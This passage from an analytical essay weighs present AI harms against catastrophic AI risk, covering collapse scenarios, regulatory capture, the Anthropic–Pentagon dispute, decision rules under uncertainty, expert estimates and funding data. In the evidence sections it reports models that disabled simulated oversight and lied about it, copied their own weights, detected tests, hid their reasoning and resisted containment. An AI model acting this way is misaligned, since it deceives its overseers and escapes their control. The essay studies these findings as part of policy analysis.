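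Her main example is a "perfect storm" in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, distrustful people riot, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

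The earlier harms could raise the risk of collapse even though none of them is catastrophic alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one attack of this kind will happen in the next 50 years. A society with trusted institutions would have a 1% chance of collapsing, and one weakened by the earlier harms would have a 5% chance. Those harms would then add four percentage points to the risk of collapse.

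Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how a COVID-19 outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is weak evidence that a collapse would be irreversible, since those economies recovered. Much of the damage in her scenario also comes from cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and war, which safety researchers already worry about. Biased hiring software and low pay for data labellers contribute little, and she accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. She presents the scenario as a thought experiment and asks researchers to test the idea with simulations.

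Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, as each change reinforces the next. Jedlička expects people to notice what is happening and organise against it, which could slow or reverse the process.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades. That example also supports Jedlička, because many governments eventually restricted smoking. But tobacco companies never controlled the police or replaced voters' labour, so opposition may have to come early to succeed. Jedlička isn't entirely reassured by the prospect of opposition, since he thinks the struggle over AI could itself cause major social conflict.

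### The critics' version

Critics can object to AI companies' power without assuming any of these future abilities. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the industry's power, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that a few companies already have too much power because they control the data, computing infrastructure and money that others depend on. In its view, promises of superhuman AI and talk of a race with China help these companies escape regulation. It recommends organising workers, enforcing competition law and setting firm limits on what companies may do.

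Gebru, in her charge of regulatory capture, adds that talk of safety can have the same effect. Capture could happen without dishonesty. Company scientists would convince officials that the danger is extreme and highly technical. Officials with few experts of their own would then ask the companies what the rules should be. The companies would recommend the tests they already run, and the law would require everyone to run them. If the tests cost €50 million a year, a company with €10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on them, while a company with €50 million in revenue would spend all of it.

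A costly rule may still be a good one, like the rule that small airlines must pay for the same safety checks as large ones. The charge that a rule serves large companies is more convincing when it burdens newcomers but leaves those companies free to do what they already do, and less convincing when it makes them liable for harm or lets a regulator stop their most profitable product. Someone who believes AI catastrophe is a real danger can use the same test, because rules that large companies wrote to suit themselves are unlikely to prevent a catastrophe either.

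Davidson and his co-authors also worry about the people who run AI companies. Their view differs from AI Now's mainly on when the danger arises and how capable AI must be to create it. In AI Now's view, the injustice has already happened, so its case for breaking up or restraining the companies would still hold if AI progress stopped.

### The Pentagon dispute

In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, led to a lawsuit over these worries. The department had been using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order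 on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of every American's life. He considered current AI too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets without a human, though he thought such weapons might one day be necessary. According to the German broadcaster DW, the Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. This reply did not settle the disagreement, because analysing legally purchased records on a huge scale might count as a lawful use.

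On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said the department had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said the government had never applied to an American company.

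Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, under different laws, and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it a proper chance to respond first. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). At the hearing in May, the two judges later in the majority had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were reason enough for caution (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

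On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The September ruling stands unless the court agrees.

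A supplier's refusal could restore some of the resistance lost when AI replaces soldiers and officials, but it is a weak substitute. A ruler who needs 100 officials needs all of them to obey, whereas a government that buys AI needs only one willing supplier. If there are five suppliers and each is 80% likely to refuse independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 67%. Anthropic's restrictions were also only contractual. Judge Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

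The government's supporters think the danger of unaccountable power comes from the company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that control of the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to the news site MeriTalk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. This objection has some force, because nobody elected Anthropic. If an AI company could switch off an army's software, its chief executive would have the kind of power that Davidson and his co-authors fear. A law against mass surveillance would take the decision away from both Hegseth and Amodei, because courts could enforce it against any department and any supplier.

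Anthropic's position also falls short of what many critics of surveillance want. It protects Americans from mass surveillance, but Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and calls partly autonomous weapons vital to defending democracy. People in other countries gain little from the restriction. Even so, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which have long campaigned against surveillance, supported Anthropic in court, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A brief against government retaliation doesn't commit anyone to a view about extinction, so the two communities can cooperate on such cases without settling their larger disagreement.

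Anthropic's refusal put at risk its agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, which counts against the view that safety talk is only marketing. It is weaker evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, because a company can give up a contract on principle and still have too much influence over the rules for its industry.

### When the remedies conflict

An AI system could take power for itself even if no person or company had much of it. For example, a cooperative owned by all its users could train a model that escaped its control. Kulveit and colleagues warn that power may pass to AI systems rather than to a small group of people. Breaking up the largest companies might prevent an oligarchy without making any model safer.

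Research that makes models reliably follow instructions reduces the chance that they will turn against everyone, but it could make them more useful to someone planning a coup, who needs AI that obeys. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and to check them for secret loyalties.

A coup could also increase the danger from misaligned AI. A comment on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who used AI to seize a country would have to trust it with the task and could not easily use humans to control it at the same time. The plotters might remove every human check on the AI and then find that it no longer obeyed them.

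Many of the usual proposals reduce one danger and may increase another:

| Proposal | Danger it could reduce | Danger it could increase |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for the most powerful models | Careless development | Dominance by the few companies that can get a licence |
| One government-run AI project | A reckless race between companies | A coup by whoever controls the project |
| Secrecy about how models work | Theft and misuse | Hidden loyalties that outsiders can't detect |
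| Open release of models | Dependence on a few companies | Misuse of a model that nobody can recall |

Suppose there is a 4% chance that humanity loses control of AI and dies out, and a separate 2% chance that a small group uses AI to set up a permanent tyranny. A single government project would halve the first risk but triple the second, raising the combined risk from 6% to 8%. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should oppose the project. Someone who thinks extinction is twice as bad would be indifferent, and anyone who thinks it is even worse should support the project. People who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about centralisation because they differ on how bad each outcome would be.

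Open release doesn't spread power as widely as it may seem. Anyone can download an open model, but a company with 10,000 times as many chips can run 10,000 times as many copies of it, so AI Now's concern about who owns the infrastructure would remain. But someone who wanted to make a virus might need only one copy with its safeguards removed.

Kasirzadeh proposes central, international oversight of the most advanced AI, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, together with a network of separate bodies that watch for growing damage in different parts of society. That would cover both of her types of risk, but it would not necessarily restrain the central body. Licences, inspections and secrecy are safer when courts, legislators and independent auditors can examine the people who run them. Several competing groups with access to the strongest systems could also check one another, though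 each additional group would give thieves another place to steal those systems from.

### Does treating present harms lower the larger risk?

Limits on surveillance are the clearest example of a remedy for both the injustice and the catastrophe. If the police can't track everyone, they are less likely to arrest an innocent person after a false match, and a future dictator would find it harder to identify opponents. Measures that preserve workers' bargaining power might also help with both, because people who can still disrupt the economy by striking have some leverage over their government.

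Reducing bias doesn't always have this effect. Face recognition that works equally well on everyone would lead to fewer wrongful arrests, but it would also be a better tool for a police state. Removing nationality from a welfare-fraud score would end a serious injustice but do almost nothing to stop a coup. Someone who wants to prevent both harms has to consider how a remedy affects the power of the people who run the system, as well as the system's accuracy.

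Some help for people who are losing out could weaken their position in the long run. If AI takes most jobs, governments may have to support people with taxes on AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the state for income while the state no longer depended on them for revenue. They call this "shifting the burden", because people would need the government to stay benevolent after losing one of their main ways to keep it benevolent. Without the payments, though, people might starve, so the warning is a reason to protect the payments by law rather than withhold them.

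Lazar and his co-authors suggested, plausibly, that practice with current AI problems would help with harder ones. A regulator that has learned to inspect and shut down a fraud-scoring system might act faster when a more dangerous system fails. In an example Kasirzadeh gives, work on making biased models easier to interpret led towards methods that safety researchers now use to study the inner workings of advanced models. But no study has measured how much correcting present harms reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

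The invented numbers for the perfect storm show how widely the size of the effect could vary. In them, weakened institutions added four percentage points to the risk of collapse. If 1,000 equally damaging scandals caused all of that weakening, preventing one would reduce the risk by 0.004 points. If a collapse would kill 10% of the world's 8 billion people, that reduction would save 32,000 lives in expectation, far more than the 1,000 from the regulator's safety research. If the scandals caused only a hundredth of the weakening, the figure would fall to 320. The audits could therefore be better or worse than the research at preventing catastrophe, depending on how much scandals weaken institutions, which nobody has measured.

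## How speculative is the catastrophe, and what follows from that?

Nobody has measured the chance of an AI catastrophe. Critics often call such a catastrophe "speculative" and contrast it with harms to identifiable people. The word can mean that the catastrophe is improbable, that it has no precedent, or that nobody has a sound basis for giving it a probability. Each of these meanings justifies a different reduction in how much weight the catastrophe gets.

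### What "speculative" can mean

A low probability of catastrophe justifies a proportional discount. The regulator's research removes one hundredth of a 1% risk of ten million deaths, so it prevents 1,000 deaths in expectation. If it removed the same fraction of a 0.01% risk, it would prevent ten, and the audits could easily do more good. At a risk of 10%, it would prevent 10,000. These figures already include the whole discount, so reducing the 1,000 further because the disaster is unlikely would count its low probability twice.

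The fact that an event has never happened justifies a lower estimate of its probability only if it has had many chances to happen. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has not happened in *n* trials, its chance on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). If each year counts as a trial, the chance is about 1% after 100 years without the event, but still 20% after three. The 20% is a poor forecast because Laplace's rule starts from an even chance before any trials. Someone who starts at 1%, as confidently as if they had already watched 100 trials, would lower their estimate only to 0.97% after three years without the event. The most capable AI systems are so new that their record can't change anyone's estimate much. Human extinction would also leave no one to record it, so we would find no extinction in our history whether the risk had been large or small.

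The third meaning is close to the one Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call a risk speculative if people don't know whether it is zero but could find out. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out an impact. This kind of doubt justifies discounting a risk only by one's confidence that it is zero. Someone who is 90% sure that an AI catastrophe is impossible, and would otherwise put the risk at 10%, should act on a risk of 1%. People who think no figure for that confidence is defensible can't make this calculation and need a different way to decide.

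### What researchers estimate

In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is about three times the median because some researchers gave very high figures. The audience at the public event at Harvard averaged 50.5%, but people who choose to attend a talk on extinction are probably more worried than most.

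Well-known figures disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of "doom" from 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, down to less than 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. It notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean a permanent loss of power. The method of averaging also matters. The ordinary average of 10% and 0.01% is about 5%, but their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 0.3%.

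Several researchers at AI companies warned of catastrophe in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). The researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

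These numbers are judgments, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check them against. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models answered the 2023 survey question, but this doesn't help much, because the models learned from human writing and so their answers are not independent of human opinion.

### The evidence in late 2026

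The broadest review of the evidence, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), drew on more than 100 experts, who disagreed greatly about how likely loss of control is. For such a disaster to happen, AI systems would need sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them against people's intentions, and access to something important, such as a power grid or cloud computers. In laboratory tests, models switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. One copied what it was told were its own code and weights to a new server. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless concluded that AI systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because agents could not yet work alone for long enough.

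That conclusion describes the models of early 2026, and progress since then has been fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR ruled out growth in computing power as the cause and found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI's own help with the research.

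The estimated speed-up is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But some well-informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year.

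Faster progress leaves less time to prevent AI from turning against people, though it doesn't show that AI will do so. If a safety method takes two years to develop and progress has doubled in pace, the method will have to work on models that would once have been four years away. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

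The most alarming evidence concerns models that the public can't use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, found that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest models can be released safely. Sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or misrepresented it. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back releases even if doing so hurt the company.

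Mills's report relies on anonymous sources and gives no count of the employees who disagree with them. It is much stronger evidence that developers struggle to control these models than that the models could kill everyone. Still, critics have a harder time than they did in 2023 dismissing loss of control as speculation about systems nobody has built.

### The sceptics

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues that followed the extinction statement of May 2023, makes one of the most detailed sceptical arguments. A species usually drives another to extinction by taking its resources, hunting it or changing its environment. The essay argues that AI does none of these and that it depends on people to mine metals, build chips and run power stations. A superintelligent system would therefore have reason to keep people alive. It could do without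 them only in a fully automated economy, and robots improve much more slowly than software. People could also intervene at each step towards that economy.

The point about physical dependence still holds, because proving theorems doesn't enable a model to mine copper. But it applies only to a system that plans its own survival. Someone who uses AI to engineer a virus needs a laboratory, not an automated economy, and the essay accepts that flawed AI in a nuclear weapons system could kill millions. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt extinction than to doubt a disaster that leaves survivors.

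Later events have weakened other parts of the essay. It described models that sometimes failed at basic logical inference, though it granted for the sake of argument that later ones might not. In 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, so the danger can no longer be dismissed on the grounds that language models can't reason. The essay also suggested that most AI researchers would refuse to stop their work, and inferred that they did not really believe in the risk. But in a survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

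The checkpoints also look less dependable now. They help only if people notice them, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a test can miss a dangerous ability. METR and Anthropic looked at the same data and disagreed about whether a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case relies less on limits to what models can do. They argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They also argue that a system that misread its instructions would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with major ones. METR's findings don't refute this, since they concern tasks that are easy to specify and grade, unlike much of the world's work. The argument about slow adoption is weakest inside the AI companies, which use their newest models for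 research before anyone else adopts them. A model that has learned to behave well only when tested could also pass the minor tasks.

Other sceptics object to how people discuss the danger. Ball's October 2026 essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its products as the work of geniuses. He thinks journalists wrongly assume that the people who build AI know best what it will do to humanity. This is a good reason to give less weight to an engineer's 10% estimate, because training models doesn't make anyone an expert on how governments would respond to a crisis. But it doesn't justify replacing the 10% with zero, and it has less force against METR, which accepts no payment from companies for its evaluations.

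In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, says that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", but that he is really worried about a thousand other things that "are already going to happen", including effects on jobs. His argument doesn't depend on how likely extinction is, so evidence that the risk is high would not refute it.

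### Deciding without a reliable probability

Suppose the regulator knows only that the risk of the disaster lies between 0.01% and 10%. The research would still remove a hundredth of that risk, and the audits would still spare 2,000 families. The regulator's choice then depends on which decision rule it uses.

| Rule | What decides the choice | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with a guess of 1% | The research prevents 1,000 expected deaths | Research |
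| Choose the option with the least bad worst outcome | The disaster could still happen after the research | Audits |
| Assume the worst probability in the range | At 10%, the research prevents 10,000 expected deaths | Research |
| Ignore chances below one in 1,000 | At 10%, the research changes the outcome one time in 1,000; at lower risks, less often | Audits, unless the risk is 10% |

Uncertainty can raise an expected value as well as lower it. Someone who sees a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10% should act on an expected risk of 1.09%, almost 11 times their best guess of 0.1%.

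The two worst-case rules favour different projects because one is based on outcomes and the other on probabilities. A regulator that considers only outcomes should fund the audits, because ten million people may die whichever project it funds and the audits would at least spare the families. The same rule could favour a ban that made the disaster impossible, unless the ban might lead to something as bad. A regulator that assumes the worst probability of disaster should fund the research, but only if it is confident that the research works. If the research might achieve nothing, and the regulator assumes the worst about that too, it should fund the audits.

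Richards and colleagues make a point similar to the rule of ignoring small chances when they draw a comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. They object that in such reasoning an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however improbable it is. The objection is sound for infinite losses, but the deaths of 8 billion people would be a finite loss, and few people would ignore a 1% chance of it. The rule also gives odd results when a programme has many parts. If a hundred projects each removed a hundredth of the risk, together they would remove all of it, yet a regulator who considered them one at a time could reject every one.

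Another approach is precaution. The 1992 Rio Declaration holds that where environmental damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This principle answers critics who would wait for proof of catastrophe, but regulators still have to judge which measures are cost-effective. A stricter version would make developers prove that a system is safe before they build it. That version can contradict itself, because pausing development could also cause irreversible harm by delaying a medical treatment. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. Measures that are easy to reverse, or useful even if the catastrophe never comes, limit the harm from a wrong decision. Narayanan and Kapoor favour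 such measures, which they call resilience.

### Would the projects work?

The break-even figure is a cut in risk, so a high risk alone does not justify the research. The regulator also needs to know how much the research would lower the risk, which is often harder to estimate than the risk itself. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether current work on misalignment will suffice as models improve. They also report that penalising models for evading oversight can teach them to evade it less visibly.

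The regulator's cut of 0.01 percentage points could be an average over very different results. Suppose the research has a 25% chance of lowering the risk by 0.05 points, a 5% chance of raising it by 0.05 points, and a 70% chance of leaving it unchanged. The average is a cut of 0.01 points. The research might raise the risk by helping companies build stronger models sooner, for example. If the chance of raising the risk were also 25%, the expected cut would be zero, even though the danger would be just as great.

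Audits can also fail. An auditor who tested only names would miss a bias against dialect, or the benefits office may ignore the findings. Even a repair that removes most of the measured bias, like the one to the American hospital software, doesn't guarantee that anyone's health improves. If the audits had only a 50% chance of working, they would spare 1,000 families in expectation instead of 2,000.

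Auditors can find out sooner whether their work helps, though. After a year they can compare the number of wrongful cuts in offices with and without an audit, and change their methods if the numbers are the same. Nobody can observe that a catastrophe has become slightly less likely, so safety researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as how often a model cheats in a test. These mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test.

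## Do the two causes compete for attention and money?

The regulator in the example can fund only one project, so funding research on catastrophe means not funding the audits. The fields of AI ethics and AI safety don't share a single budget. Whether one field displaces the other is a question of fact, and the answer could differ for public concern, research, funding and law.

Critics have often assumed that the two causes compete. As *Big bang, low bar* recounts, a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". But alarm about extinction displaces work on present harms only if there would have been more of that work without the alarm. This can happen even when spending on present harms grows. If spending on audits rises from €100 million to €120 million but would have risen to €150 million without the alarm, the alarm has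 displaced €30 million. A fall in spending doesn't prove displacement, because a change of government could have caused it.

In late 2023, someone who worked in AI governance and leaned towards the safety side made an early attempt to check the claim in a post on an internet forum. Google searches for prominent AI ethicists and their organisations had mostly held steady or risen after extinction became news that spring. The ethicists were also gaining Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and foundations were still giving them grants. President Biden's executive order of that October covered bias, privacy and lost jobs. Against this, three of the four round tables on risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November dealt with subjects related to catastrophe. The writer considered each piece of evidence weak on its own, but thought that together they gave some reason to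 believe that talk of extinction had not drained attention or money from present harms. However, ChatGPT had made every AI topic more popular, so the ethicists might have gained even more attention without that talk.

### What the public worries about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how reading about existential risk from AI affects public concern about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they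 differed in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, or how large its impact would be. The June experiment used all three ratings. The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of *immediate* harms. The last column gives the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses.

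| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
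| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven ratings fell. In May, people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less, as the critics would predict, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance at the 0.05 level. The larger June experiment did not reproduce this drop. Participants in June also rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe and about equally serious if they happened.

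This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A survey respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, while a parliamentary committee with time for only one has to choose. The participants were also members of the public who answered after reading five headlines, not legislators, editors or funders who had heard the same message for years. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was careful to say, in a University of Zurich news release, that talk of distant dangers need not make people less alert to current ones. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far when it cites the study as proof that the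 claim of distraction "simply is not true".

Safety advocates who want public support may have a reason to talk more about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They report that concern about AI rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health.

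### Two groups of researchers

AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Based on keywords, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both. Among authors with more than one paper, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same field. If two equally large groups chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%.

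Other results in the study suggest a narrower gap. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had published work that matched both sets of keywords. A safety researcher can reach 16.9% of ethics researchers within five co-author links. That figure would be 21.5% if the "safety" and "ethics" labels were shuffled randomly among the same authors, so the divide is real but not very wide by this measure. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the fields. But the figure is still 86.4% with shuffled labels, because a few prolific authors would connect almost any such network.

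In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined how researchers write about each other's fields in 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. It classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". Of the other 163 papers, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without connecting them, 59 tried to bridge them and 32 attacked the other field's position. Attacks made up 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers.

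The 95.4% is weaker evidence of hostility than it sounds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the dispute, but the category includes every paper that scored low on both scales. A paper on how robots cope with unfamiliar rooms would count as disengaged even if its authors had never heard of the dispute. The scores are also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, their scores agreed only moderately with the model's at first. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

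The fact that safety and ethics researchers rarely write papers together doesn't show that safety research has grown at the expense of ethics research. Silva and Oduro's counts for *Whose Safety?* suggest it hasn't, because safety papers multiplied between 2020 and 2025 while the share of ethics papers held roughly steady. Even so, the ethics share might have grown if safety had not attracted so many newcomers. Bristow and colleagues record ethicists' complaint that safety advocates are better at recruiting college students. Nobody has counted the graduates who would have studied hiring software, for example, but took better-paid safety jobs, though each is a loss to AI ethics even if no funder has moved any money.

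### Who pays for what

Known funding for the two causes is very unequal. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

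Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grant-making platform updated on 1 November, lists 13 funders whose figures total about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total is a rough forecast that counts some money twice, because funders on the list give to one another. It also includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which has not published its grants in this area, and up to $100 million from a Swiss nonprofit that also supports animal welfare.

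There is no comparable total for AI ethics. The largest pledge is Humanity AI, through which ten American foundations have committed $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists its subjects as democracy, education, culture, labour and security, so bias and surveillance will receive only part of the money. In May 2026 the foundations announced just over $18 million in grants from their shared fund, including $500,000 each for the AI Now Institute and for DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, according to Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. By comparison, Coefficient Giving's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for one safety laboratory, Redwood Research. European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from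 our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports that the fund distributed €2.4 million in 2025 and received a record 325 proposals for its grants on AI accountability.

The $1.85 billion for safety is more than 18 times the $100 million for ethics, but the two figures measure different things. Universities, governments and civil rights groups pay for much of the work on bias and surveillance from general budgets, which no list of AI grants includes. The safety total leaves out what AI companies spend on their own research. Costs also differ. Coefficient Giving encourages laboratories to ask for more computing power and higher salaries, whereas a team that interviews benefit claimants needs little computing power. The gap in philanthropic money is probably large, but its size is unknown.

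Even an exact ratio wouldn't show that spending on AI safety had reduced spending on AI ethics. Coefficient Giving's other main causes include global health and farm animals, so a dollar it withheld from AI safety might go to malaria nets rather than audits. It says it is increasing its spending on those causes this year too. The foundations behind Humanity AI are different donors, and they have become more generous since extinction entered the debate. In November 2023, a group of ten foundations had pledged a little over $200 million for similar work. None of these figures shows a funder moving money from work on bias to work on extinction, but they also wouldn't show whether a foundation had considered paying for audits and chosen safety research instead.

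Some groups that work on present harms have lost money for reasons unrelated to concern about extinction. Tech Policy Press' *100 Days of Trump* cites an early 2025 survey in which 71% of digital rights organisations in "Global Majority" countries, roughly those outside the rich West, had already scaled back their programmes. It links this to US government cuts and growing pressure from states and companies. *How Civil Society Is Fighting to Protect Digital Rights Amid Global Crisis*, also from Tech Policy Press, reports a forecast that government support for human rights advocacy would fall by 28% by 2026. Much of this work doesn't involve AI, but the same organisations often monitor state surveillance.

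### Laws and institutions

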